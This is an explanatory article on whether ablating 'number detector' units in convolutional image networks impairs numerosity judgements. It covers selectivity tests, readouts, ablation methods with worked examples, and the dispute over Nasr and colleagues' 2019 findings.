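# What ablation and pruning show about number-detector units in convolutional networks

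## Number detectors, readouts and ablation

A number detector is a unit in an artificial neural network whose average activity changes with the number of items in a picture but not, according to a statistical test, with the kind of display. Convolutional networks are image-recognition systems loosely modelled on the visual pathway of animals. In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported number detectors in a convolutional network that had been trained only to name objects. The finding drew interest because the network had not been trained on number, and because some neurons in monkeys, crows and people respond to number in much the same way.

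A unit's activity can track number closely even if the unit contributes nothing to judgements of number. One way to test whether number detectors contribute is to remove them and measure how those judgements change. Several groups have done this and reached different answers, partly because they removed different units and measured the effects in different ways.

### Numerosity

Numerosity is the number of items in a visual scene, as a person or animal perceives it without counting. *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* (Zanon, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that species from bees to primates can tell numerosities apart. These judgements are approximate. Two numerosities are easier to distinguish the more they differ (the distance effect), and a given difference is harder to see between large sets than between small ones (the size effect).

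The distance effect and the size effect both appear in an experiment by Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026), in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*. They showed 33 adults pairs of dot arrays, one of which always held 55 dots, and asked which array held more. When the other array had fewer than 55 dots, people answered about 9 milliseconds faster for each additional dot of difference, which is the distance effect. The size effect appears in the difference between arrays of 11 to 54 dots and arrays of 56 to 99 dots. Both ranges cover the same distances from 55, but people took an average of 743 milliseconds for the smaller arrays and 815 for the larger ones.

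Weber's law links the distance effect and the size effect. In the form given by Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, the smallest difference that a viewer can reliably notice, divided by the size of the reference set, is a constant. For sets of 4 to 30 dots, shown too briefly to count, that constant averaged 0.55 in 20 adults and also in two macaques. At 0.55, a viewer needs a difference of five or six items from a set of 10, and of about 11 from a set of 20. Performance therefore depends on the ratio of the two numerosities. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026), in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, describe this as the most frequently quoted account of both effects. If it is right, a network whose errors depend on ratio will show both effects, and they should count as a single resemblance to animals.

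In every experiment in this field, an animal or a network that appears to respond to number could be responding to area, because more dots usually means more total dot area and higher density. Nieder points out that no single display can hold all of these features constant. Experimenters therefore use several kinds of display, each controlling a different feature, and look for responses that stay the same across them. This is why the definition of a number detector refers to the kind of display as well as to number.

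### Number neurons

Neurons that respond to numerosity fall into two broad classes. A tuned neuron responds most strongly to one numerosity, its preferred numerosity, and less as the number of items gets further from it. Zanon and colleagues call these cells "number neurons". Researchers have found them in the parietal and prefrontal cortex of mammals, in a comparable brain region in crows and chicks, and recently in zebrafish larvae a few days old.

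In the other class, a unit's response only rises, or only falls, as the number of items grows, so it has no peak. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) reports graded responses of this kind in monkey neurons across a range from 2 to 32 items. *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?* (Chen and Verguts, 2013) calls the scheme summation coding, and a network unit that behaves this way is a summation unit. No single summation unit responds selectively to four items, but an observer can recover the number from the pooled activity of many. In several computational models, summation units form an earlier stage, and the network builds tuned units from them.

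In practice the classes are hard to tell apart. Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues (2025), in *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses*, note that a neuron tuned to the largest number in an experiment looks like one whose response simply rises with number. If the displays hold one to five dots, a neuron that prefers five and a neuron whose response would keep rising up to fifty produce the same curve.

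The usual statistical test does not separate summation units from tuned ones either. The test, an analysis of variance (ANOVA), checks whether average responses differ between conditions by more than chance would produce. A neuron passes if its response differs between numerosities and shows no significant effect of the kind of display, alone or in combination with numerosity. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, applied a similar test to neurons in a visual area of two pigeons. The responses of the neurons that passed rose or fell roughly steadily with numerosity, without the mid-range peaks that tuned cells show. Since researchers identify number detectors in networks with much the same test, their "number detectors" can include summation units as well as tuned ones.

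Most of this evidence comes from recordings, which show that a cell's activity correlates with number. Evidence that behaviour depends on the cells is rarer. Zanon and colleagues cite one case, a specific population of neurons that fruit flies need for their behavioural responses to number. The equivalent experiment is far easier in an artificial network, where a researcher can switch off any unit precisely.

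### Layers, units and readouts

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every position of its input. Each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid of values that measure how strongly a visual feature is present at each position. A unit is one cell in a feature map.

For example, the network in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first convolutional layer has 32 feature maps at full resolution. Pooling layers between convolutions shrink the maps by keeping only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, while the number of maps grows. The last convolutional layer has 768 maps of 7 by 7 positions, or 37,632 units. The network then averages each map over its 49 positions and turns the 768 averages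 into 1,000 probabilities, one for each object category. After training on 1.2 million photographs, it named the object correctly in 48.6 per cent of new images, compared with 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

None of those 1,000 outputs stands for a number, so to get a judgement of number the experimenter has to add a readout (also called a decoder). This is a separate classifier that learns from labelled examples to identify or compare numerosities from the activity of the network's units. A network's reported performance on number is the performance of this readout, and it depends on which units feed the readout and what task the readout has to do.

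Studies differ in which units they decode from and what task they train the decoder to do. Nasr and Nieder trained a classifier on the activity of number detectors alone to decide whether two images held the same number of dots, from zero to four. It was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, to decide which of two arrays held more dots. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) fitted a separate decoder to each of a network's eight layers to choose among 16 numerosities.

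In Nasr and Nieder's design, every input to the readout is a number detector, so ablating number detectors always removes inputs the readout was built to use. A readout with access to a whole layer can still use the other units. Removing the same detectors could therefore do serious damage in one experiment and almost none in the other, even if the network itself works the same way in both.

Cho and colleagues' classifier reached 85.4 per cent on a network trained on photographs and 84.5 per cent on the same network with random weights. A readout can evidently score almost as well on a simple comparison task without any visual learning in the underlying network, so a good score doesn't show that such learning took place.

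### Ablation, pruning and RSA

Ablation, or silencing, means removing a unit's contribution and measuring what changes. The experimenter sets the unit's activity to zero, or to its average over many images, and runs the rest of the system as before. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) defines a neuron as causally important for a task if ablating it significantly harms performance on that task.

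Engineers prune networks to make them smaller and faster. Truong (2026), in *Modeling Cognition by Pruning and Topography-Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, notes that common vision models can lose 90 per cent of their weights with a drop in accuracy of less than ten percentage points. In research on number, experimenters instead use pruning to find which units serve a stated criterion. They rank units by how much each contributes to it, keep the subset that serves it best and discard the rest. In an ablation study, by contrast, they choose the units first and then test what those units do for performance.

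Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by how closely they agree on which stimuli are similar. For a network, the experimenter records the pattern of activity each image produces and computes one minus the correlation between the patterns for every pair of images. The experimenter can then correlate this table of dissimilarities with a second table for the same images, drawn from brain recordings, human judgements or a theory.

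Truong's second table is theoretical. It defines the dissimilarity of two displays as the difference between the logarithms of their numerosities, following the ratio rule described above. On that scale, 6 and 10 dots are about as far apart as 17 and 29 because their ratios are similar (1.67 and 1.71), although the plain differences are 4 and 12. RSA uses no trained classifier. Its score is a correlation between tables, and the standard version weights every unit equally.

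### What an ablation result refers to

Whether removing number detectors impairs a network's number perception depends on which units the experimenter removes, which readout the experimenter removes them from, and how the impairment is measured, so the question needs to specify all three.

The ablated units might be all the number detectors in a layer, or only those with one preferred numerosity. Either way, the result needs a control, normally removing the same number of randomly chosen units, because losing enough units of any kind will degrade most readouts. Harm might mean lower overall accuracy, more errors at one particular numerosity, or a weaker correlation in RSA. Ablation can affect one of these measures much more than another. For example, a readout could lose its ability to recognize empty displays but keep most of its accuracy on everything else.

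The experimenter must also choose whether to keep the readout fixed after removing units or refit it by training it again on the units that remain. Let A(U) be the accuracy of a readout trained and tested on a set of units U, and let S be the units removed. With a refitted readout, the harm is A(U) minus A(U without S), which measures how much usable information about number has been lost from the units altogether, at least for a readout of that type. With a fixed readout, the harm is A(U) minus the accuracy of the original readout when S no longer contributes, which measures how much that readout relied on S.

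Cho and colleagues refit linear decoders to measure how accurately a quantity can be read from activity they have altered, and hold the decoder fixed to measure how much the decoder depends on the part they remove.

### Four properties of a unit

Much of the argument over number detectors comes from sliding between four claims about a unit.

| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | Its average response varies with numerosity but not with the kind of display | ANOVA on the unit's own responses |
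| Informative | Its activity improves an estimate of numerosity, alone or combined with other units | Add it to a readout, refit, and see whether accuracy rises |
| Sufficient | A stated readout succeeds from this unit, or this group, alone | Train the readout on nothing else |
| Necessary | A stated readout fails without this unit, or this group | Ablate it and compare with a random control |

Selectivity depends only on a unit and a set of displays. Sufficiency and necessity make sense only once somebody has specified a readout.

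A toy example shows that a unit can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose that unit A's response equals the number of dots plus their size, and unit B's response equals their size alone. Four dots of size 1 produce responses of 5 in A and 1 in B, while two dots of size 3 produce 5 and 3. Neither unit is a number detector, because A's response varies with dot size and B's doesn't depend on number. But subtracting B's response from A's gives the correct number in both cases, 4 and 2. Both units are informative, together they are sufficient, and each is necessary to a readout that has no other inputs. This is a small population code, in which the information lies in the units' joint activity.

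If we add a unit C that responds only to the number of dots, C is selective and sufficient by itself. If a fixed readout puts all its weight on C, ablating C destroys the readout. If the experimenter then refits the readout, it recovers completely by using A and B, so C is not necessary.

In real networks, a group of units can be necessary even when no single unit in it is. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes two such units in a small digit-recognition network. With either one removed, the network still correctly classified most images of the digit six. With both removed, it misclassified a large share of them, so testing units one at a time would have missed the importance of both.

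Sufficiency and necessity also call for separate experiments, as in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), which examined neurons in a language model that help a classifier tell machine-written text from human writing. To test necessity, the researchers set the selected neurons to their average activity and left the classifier fixed. Its accuracy on text from GPT-4 fell by 0.03 percentage points from 98.8 per cent. The classifier drew on 9,216 neurons, thousands of which carried overlapping information. For one of the six text generators, the loss was larger, at 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for neurons picked at random.

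## Why a selective unit need not be a necessary one

Like the text classifier, any readout that pools many units may stay accurate after losing its most selective inputs, because the remaining units carry the same information in smaller amounts. A readout can also depend on a unit whose average activity does not change with number. Constructed examples, with figures calculated rather than measured in a real network, make both cases easy to check.

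### A readout with 100 inputs

Suppose a linear readout has to tell four dots from eight using the activity of 100 units. Every unit averages 0 for four dots. For eight dots, ten selective units average 1 and the other 90, the weak units, average 0.3. Each unit's activity also varies from image to image, independently of the other units, with a standard deviation of 1. Neuroscientists call this variation noise. A convolutional network normally responds identically to the same image, so its noise comes from differences between images that show the same number of dots, such as the dots' size and position.

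The best linear readout multiplies each unit's activity by the difference between that unit's two averages (1 or 0.3) and adds up the results. It answers "eight" if the total exceeds a threshold halfway between the average totals for four and eight dots. Its accuracy depends on d' (pronounced "d prime"), which is the distance between those average totals divided by the standard deviation of the total. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, the square of d' is the sum of the squared differences:

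d'² = 10 × 1² + 90 × 0.3² = 10 + 8.1 = 18.1

This makes d' 4.25. The threshold lies half that distance from each average, so if the noise follows a bell curve, the readout is right with probability Φ(d'/2). Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations above the mean. Here Φ(2.13) is 98.3 per cent. Each unit adds separately to d'², so it is easy to work out how much accuracy is lost when units are removed and the readout is refitted.

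| Units that remain | d'² | Accuracy of a refitted readout |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 18.1 | 98.3% |
| 10 selective, 80 weak | 17.2 | 98.1% |
| 10 selective | 10.0 | 94.3% |
| 90 weak | 8.1 | 92.3% |

Either group alone is enough for more than 90 per cent accuracy, so neither is necessary for it. Individually, selective units still matter more, since each adds as much to d'² as 11 weak units do. Removing all ten selective units lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for removing ten weak units.

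Accuracy understates what the readout has lost, because it started close to 100 per cent. The ten selective units supply 55 per cent of d'². If all the differences were twice as large, as they might be for two numerosities further apart, removing these units would still remove 55 per cent of d'², but accuracy would fall only from almost 100 to 99.8 per cent.

A statistical test labels more of the weak units selective when the experimenter uses more images. With 50 images of each numerosity, a difference of 0.3 averages 1.5 standard errors. The usual 5 per cent threshold requires about 2, so most weak units fail. With 200 images, the same difference averages 3 standard errors and most of them pass. An experimenter with the smaller set could remove every unit that passed and still leave about 30 per cent of d'² in units labelled unselective.

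Populations of real neurons show a similar mixture. In *Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices*, Lee, James and colleagues (2026) had mice watch moving dots that either all went the same way or spread out around a mean direction. In the sessions with the narrowest spread, about a third of 1,312 neurons in primary visual cortex were selective for the mean direction in at least one kind of display, but only 13 per cent were selective in both. The population encoded the mean direction robustly even though most of its neurons were not significantly tuned. The test for number detectors also requires consistency across displays, so it too may exclude many informative units.

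### Shared noise and backup components

The worked example assumes independent noise. Populations of similar units that share noise are more redundant still. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, analyse N neurons with identical tuning, where the noise of every pair has the same correlation, c. If each neuron has a d' of 1 by itself, their formula for the population becomes

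d'² = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

With independent noise (c = 0), d'² is 100 for 100 neurons and 1,000 for 1,000. With c = 0.1, a value reported as typical of neurons in the cortex and retina, d'² is about 9 for 100 neurons and only 10 for 1,000, because averaging cannot remove noise that all the neurons share. At this level of correlation, removing 900 of 1,000 equally selective neurons would lower the accuracy of a refitted readout only from 94.2 to 93.5 per cent. Units in a convolutional layer probably share much of their noise too, since a change in dot size or spacing affects many of them at once.

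When part of a network is removed, later parts can also compensate. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the early language model GPT-2 small on sentences where it has to choose the correct one of two names. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help write the correct name to the output. The model's margin in favour of that name was 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

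Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in an intact network can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such backups are dormant. In the language models they tested, the compensating components already opposed the signal in the intact model, and removing the signal released that opposition. On both accounts, an experimenter who sees little change after ablating a component may underestimate what that component did.

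This kind of compensation requires layers downstream of the ablated units. If the experimenter removes units from the layer that feeds the readout, only the readout can adjust, and it can't do so if it is fixed.

### Removing the same ten units in different ways

The readouts in the table learned new weights after each removal. With a fixed readout, the result also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing activity.

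Mean ablation sets each of the ten selective units to 0.5, its average over the two numerosities. Each unit then adds a constant 0.5 to the total, so the threshold stays halfway between the two average totals. Accuracy is 92.3 per cent, the same as a refitted readout gets from the weak units.

Zero ablation removes that constant as well. The average totals are now 0 for four dots and 8.1 for eight, but the threshold is still at its original 9.05. The readout classifies 99.9 per cent of the four-dot images correctly and 37 per cent of the eight-dot images, or 68 per cent overall. The drop in accuracy is about five times as large as under mean ablation, even though the weak units carry exactly as much information in both cases.

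A readout trained on the ten selective units alone falls to 50 per cent, or chance, when they are ablated, because all its inputs are then constant. Nasr and Nieder silenced the units tuned to zero among their classifier's inputs. Their classifier is closer to this case than a whole-layer readout is.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, describes the general difference between zero and mean ablation. Zero ablation removes both a component's average activity and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The variation distinguishes one input from another, but later computations may also depend on the average.

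Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of harm from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage done when the replacement value conveys false or inconsistent information. In the worked example, zero ablation lowers performance by 30 points, 6 from deletion and 24 from spoofing.

To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component with the constant that does the least harm, a method they call optimal ablation. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11 per cent as much harm as zero ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage from zero and mean ablation on this task came from the replacement value.

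Ahmad and colleagues assign every ablation a dose. A dose of +1 leaves a component's signal unchanged, 0 removes the signal's difference between two classes of input, and −1 gives the component the value it would have for the opposite class. In the worked example, mean ablation has a dose of 0 on both four-dot and eight-dot images. Zero ablation sets the selective units to their average value for four dots whatever the image shows, so the readout always receives evidence for four dots. The average dose of zero ablation is therefore +1 on four-dot images and −1 on eight-dot images.

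Mean ablation can do more damage than setting units to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. As more feature maps were removed, setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. The paper also found that a unit's selectivity for object classes was a poor guide to its importance.

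The layers after the ablated units may be part of the explanation. Li and Janson show that the average is the best constant replacement, by a squared-error measure, when the downstream computation is linear, as it is in the worked example up to the threshold. In an 11-layer network like those Morcos and colleagues used, most feature maps feed further nonlinear layers. Each unit's output in such a network cannot fall below zero, so zero may also be a common value. A unit that outputs 0 on nine images out of ten and 10 on the other has an average of 1, a value it never takes.

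Resample ablation replaces a unit's activity with its activity on another, randomly chosen input, so the unit never takes an impossible value. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled method for that reason, and notes that zero is typically an abnormal value for networks trained without components being switched off. But a value that is normal for one unit can still conflict with the activity of the units around it. A result that holds under more than one method therefore deserves more confidence than one from zero ablation alone.

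### Units that carry no signal of their own

An unselective unit can be necessary if it shares noise with a selective one. Suppose unit A averages 0 for four dots and 1 for eight, while unit B averages 0 for both. The two units share noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

A readout that uses A alone has a d' of 0.98 and is right 69 per cent of the time. One that uses B alone is right 50 per cent of the time. But if the readout subtracts B from A, the shared noise cancels. The difference in signal is then 1 and the remaining private noise is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, so d' rises to 3.54 and accuracy to 96 per cent. Removing B lowers accuracy by 27 points, and refitting the readout recovers none of that loss because only A remains. B would count as unselective in a test of average responses, so an experimenter who ablated only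 selective units would never remove it.

In a convolutional network, dot size could play the part of the shared noise, as it did in the earlier toy example.

The same effect occurs in living animals. *Untuned but not irrelevant* (Zylberberg, 2017) combines calculations with neural recordings to show that untuned neurons can improve the coding of a stimulus. This differs from the contribution of the 90 weak units in the first example because it does not depend on weak tuning that experimenters had overlooked. Under some conditions, replacing tuned neurons with untuned ones makes a population more informative.

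*Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles* (2017) reports a related result from monkeys doing a spatial memory task. The researchers searched for small groups of neurons from which a linear decoder could read the remembered location nearly as well as possible. These groups often included neurons that were poorly selective for location but improved decoding by changing the pattern of correlations in the group. The study also found that correlations could impair decoding, depending on the group's size and its neurons' tuning.

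Correlations may also carry information if their strength changes with the stimulus. Kim, Panichello and Moore (2026), in *Condition-Dependent Noise Correlations without Condition-Dependent Spike Counts*, recorded 8,225 units in the prefrontal cortex of three macaques that had to remember one of eight locations. They removed neurons from a linear decoder in order of importance and recalculated its accuracy after each removal. Once accuracy fell to chance, they classed the remaining neurons as non-selective. The noise correlation still changed with the remembered location in many pairs of these neurons, about as often as in selective pairs.

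In the simplest case, only the correlation between units changes with the stimulus, and each unit's average response stays the same. A linear readout cannot use that information because any weighted sum of the units has the same average for every stimulus. A readout sensitive to correlations could, in principle. Kim and colleagues have not yet measured how much information such correlations provide, and they note that the number of trials needed to train such a readout grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons. In studies of number detectors, units that are useless to a linear readout may therefore still be useful to a nonlinear one.

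### Fixed and refitted readouts

Adding a third unit, C, to A and B shows how much refitting the readout can matter. C has the same shared noise as B, private noise of the same size and no signal. A readout that subtracts the average of B and C from A is right 97.9 per cent of the time. If the experimenter sets B to its average and keeps the readout fixed, the readout cancels only half of the shared noise and its accuracy falls to 82 per cent. A refitted readout can subtract C in full, which brings accuracy back to 96 per cent. The original readout relied heavily on B, although the population loses little information without it.

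A successful refitted readout shows that the remaining units contain enough information about number, but not that the network uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many readouts can reach the same accuracy from different patterns of activity, and that accuracy alone cannot show which pattern the network uses, if any. Finding this out requires changing the activity and observing the network's own output.

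Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, made this comparison in a vision transformer trained to count from one to ten objects. This type of network divides an image into patches and keeps a set of activity values for each patch, plus a separate summary that it uses to produce its answer. Huang and Chang copied activity produced by one image into the network as it processed an image with a different count, and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained linear readouts to recover the count from the same activity.

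In the final layers, a readout recovered the count from object patches with more than 90 per cent accuracy, even though replacing the activity of those patches no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, the readout was much less accurate, but copying activity from a single object patch could change the answer from one to two. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern across 20 pairs of images.

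This comparison is impossible in a network trained only to name objects, because the network has no output about number that could change. Its number detectors can be necessary only for naming objects or for a readout that an experimenter adds.

### When removal does no harm

A null result may mean that the removed units were irrelevant, or that other units carry the same information. To test for redundancy, the experimenter can train a readout on the removed units alone. In the first example it would reach 94.3 per cent, so the ten selective units are informative even though the original readout can perform well without them. The experimenter can also remove the suspected substitutes along with the original units. Gong and colleagues rank possible backups by how much the effect of ablating each one grows once the original components are removed.

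Neither test is enough by itself. Unit B performs at chance alone but improves a readout that includes A, so before calling a group of units irrelevant, the experimenter should also check that adding it to other groups does not help. The readout should be suited to the information being tested, and the task should be hard enough that losing information would noticeably lower accuracy. If every difference in the first example were doubled, a test set of a few hundred images would probably miss the loss of more than half of d'².

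Removing units may also have little effect on a fixed readout because the readout gave them little weight, even though they contain plenty of information. This could happen if the readout had learned to use other units that were equally good. A null result would then reflect the readout's weights. Refitting the readout will not reveal this, because it can use the same alternatives. A readout trained only on the removed units will show whether they contain the information.

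### When removal does harm

The first comparison to make is with a random control group. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used such groups to test sets of components in five language models. Each control set had the same number and types of components as the original set, all drawn from outside it. To measure necessity, they subtracted the model's accuracy without the original set from its accuracy without the control set, then divided by the intact model's accuracy. They found that their conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation.

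In the first example, with refitted readouts, this measure is (98.1 − 92.3) / 98.3, or 0.06. A control group drawn from all 100 units would contain one selective unit on average, and removing the group would leave accuracy at about 97.8 per cent. The selective units look slightly less important against this control than against one drawn only from the weak units.

Matching for size does not control for abnormal activity. Suppose that ten of the weak units have a constant 5 added to their activity on every image, and that the readout's original threshold accounts for it. The constant carries no information about number. Yet setting those ten units to zero while keeping the readout fixed lowers accuracy to about 52 per cent, below the 68 per cent left after zero ablation of the ten selective units in the original example. A refitted readout would still score 98.1 per cent.

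Control groups should also match the removed units in average activity, particularly in zero ablation. If number detectors are more active than other units, zeroing them could do more damage for that reason alone. Refitting the readout is a separate check, because it corrects a misplaced threshold, provided there are enough images to train the new readout.

Zero ablation of the selective units barely changed accuracy on four-dot images but caused errors on most eight-dot images, which is the pattern a misplaced threshold produces. Mean ablation raised the error rate equally for both.

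Graded removal shows how the damage builds up. For the table, the experimenter shrinks the activity of the ten selective units in steps, either towards its average or towards zero, and leaves the readout fixed.

| Activity or variation kept | Shrunk towards the average | Shrunk towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| 25% | 96.4% | 85.0% |
| 0% | 92.3% | 68.4% |

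The two procedures already give different results at the halfway point, where the selective units still vary with number. Ahmad and colleagues argue more broadly for graded removal, because a single ablation cannot show whether another component responds in proportion to the lost signal or switches on once the loss passes some level. They fitted straight lines to components' contributions at three doses and used them to predict contributions at intermediate doses. The lines accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, which favours a proportional response within the normal range of activity.

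Damage that remains after these controls may still not be specific to number. Li and Subramani compared the damage from removing a task's own set of components with the damage from removing sets identified for other tasks. When the components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing a task's own set did only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more damage, depending on how they chose the sets. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. To run the equivalent test on number detectors, an experimenter would remove them and measure performance on both number and another judgement, such as the size of the dots or the name of an object.

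## The 2019 discovery and the dispute over how many detectors there are

Experimenters have to identify a network's number detectors before they can ablate them. The usual method comes from *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019), which adapted it from recordings in monkeys. The paper identified almost a tenth of the units in one layer as number detectors. A year later, two other researchers ran the same test with more images and found no number detectors.

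### The network and its 336 images

The network had the same layout and object-naming task as the one in Nasr and Nieder's later study, and it named the object correctly in 49.9 per cent of 50,000 new photographs. Nasr and colleagues then removed the part that produces category names, fed pictures of dots to the rest of the network, and recorded the activity of all 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer.

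Each picture held one dot or an even number of dots from 2 to 30, giving 16 numerosities. In the standard displays, every dot had a radius of about 7 pixels, so total dot area grew with number. A second kind of display kept the total area at 1,200 pixels and the average spacing between dots roughly constant. The third kind mixed circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles, and for more than four items it kept the outer boundary of the group constant. There were seven images for each of the 48 combinations of numerosity and display, or 336 in all, a number chosen to match the monkey experiments.

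### The test for a selective unit

For each unit, a two-way analysis of variance divides the variation in its 336 responses into four parts. The first is variation between the average responses to the 16 numerosities, and the second is variation between the average responses to the three kinds of display. The third is the interaction, where the effect of number depends on the display, as when a unit responds most to four dots in one kind of display and to ten in another. The fourth is variation among the seven images for each combination of numerosity and display, which is treated as noise.

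The test then calculates a ratio, F, for numerosity, for display and for their interaction:

F = (variation due to the effect / its degrees of freedom) / (variation within combinations / 288)

An effect's degrees of freedom are the number of independent differences it involves, which is 15 for numerosity, 2 for display and 30 for their interaction. The 288 is the number of images minus the number of combinations of numerosity and display. If numerosity has no effect on a unit, F for numerosity averages about 1 and exceeds 2.1 in 1 per cent of cases. Nasr and colleagues called a unit number-selective if its numerosity effect passed this threshold and neither the display nor the interaction had a significant effect.

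The test identified 3,601 units, or 9.6 per cent of the layer. In the same year, DeWind's *The number sense is an emergent property* separately reported number sensitivity in an object-recognition network.

The units' preferred numerosities covered the whole range, but most were small. One dot was the preference of 1,110 units, and 78 per cent of units preferred six or fewer. Every unit must respond most to some numerosity, so even random responses would produce a peak. The gradual decline on either side of the peak is better evidence of tuning. When Nasr and colleagues averaged the responses of units with the same preference, the average declined steadily with distance from the preferred numerosity, and the curves were wider for larger numbers. On a logarithmic scale their width was nearly constant, as Weber's law would suggest. Square-root and cube-root scales fitted about equally well,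 so the data support a compressed number scale, but not specifically a logarithmic one.

### A readout built from selective units

Nasr and colleagues tested whether the selective units could support a judgement of number by training a small network to decide whether two images held the same number of dots. Its only inputs were the selective units' responses to the two images. These fed an intermediate layer of 16 units, followed by a "match" output and a "no match" output. When the numbers differed, the second image held 0.4, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.6 times as many dots as the first. The object-recognition network stayed fixed throughout. After training on 4,800 images, the small network was right on 81 per cent of new pairs, where chance was 50 per cent. Its errors showed both the distance effect and the size effect.

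This shows that the selective units are sufficient for the task, given this kind of readout. It doesn't show whether they are necessary, because the readout had access only to those units. The layer held another 34,031 units, and the study reports no readout trained on those, or on 3,601 units drawn at random. Either readout might also have scored 81 per cent. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the weakly tuned units alone supported 92.3 per cent accuracy.

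The second piece of evidence came from the readout's mistakes. When it answered wrongly, the units' average response to their preferred numerosity was 91 per cent of its level on correct trials, a statistically significant drop. Nieder's laboratory had seen the same effect in monkeys. There, it suggests that the cells may be involved in the decision, since the animal could in principle have used many others. The artificial readout, however, could use only these units, so its errors had to coincide with some difference in their activity.

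The drop in response on error trials is also only a correlation. Some arrangements of dots may excite the whole layer weakly, in which case the unselective units would respond less on those trials too. Comparing the two groups of units would show whether the drop is specific to number detectors. To test whether the weaker response causes the errors, researchers would have to intervene, for example by restoring the response to its usual level on those images and checking whether the network's answer changes.

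### Removing the summation units

The 2019 study included one ablation, of summation units rather than tuned ones. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether their network built its tuned units from summation units, as earlier models had. They defined a summation unit as a selective unit that preferred either 1 or 30 dots and for which a straight line explained more than half of the variation in responses (R² above 0.5). Only 0.5 per cent of units in the last layer met this definition, and 0.9 and 2.3 per cent in the two layers before it.

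They set the responses of the summation units to zero and repeated their analyses. The share of tuned units, their preferences and their average tuning curves stayed much the same. Accuracy on the matching task fell from 81 to 77 per cent. They called the drop mild and concluded that the network's performance did not depend on these units.

The result does not establish whether summation units matter more to the readout than its other inputs. In the last layer, 0.5 per cent is about 190 units, or roughly 5 per cent of the readout's inputs. Nasr and colleagues had silenced a random 75 per cent of the inputs at every training step, a standard technique called dropout that stops a readout from relying on a few of them. After such training, losing a random 5 per cent should have little effect, yet the readout lost 4 of its 31 points above chance. Summation units may therefore have mattered more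 than the average input, or the damage may have come from zeroing units in the two earlier layers, which changes the activity of everything downstream. Removing equal numbers of random units from the same layers would help to decide between these explanations.

The straight-line rule also excludes from the summation units some units whose responses only fall. A response proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of dots, falls throughout the range, but it drops so steeply at first that a straight line fits it poorly across the 16 numerosities (R² = 0.46), and the rule would class the unit as tuned to one. A straight line fits a response proportional to the logarithm of n, which only rises, much better (R² = 0.84). Of the 1,243 selective units that preferred 1 or 30 dots, only about 190 counted as summation units. Many of the others, which the ablation left in place, may also have responses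 that only rise or only fall.

### More images, fewer detectors

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the list of detectors was an artefact of testing 37,632 units with only 336 images. They trained a network of the same design on the same photographs and applied the same analysis of variance, but varied the number of images per combination from 5 to 100. The share of units that counted as number-selective fell from 9.6 per cent with 7 images to about 2 per cent with 20 and zero with 80.

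Zhang and Wu then tested an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. On the original number of images, 12.8 per cent of its units passed, more than in the trained network, and their average curves had peaks like those of monkey neurons. This share also fell sharply as the number of images grew. Zhang and Wu considered number detectors in a random network absurd, and concluded that the original claim was wrong.

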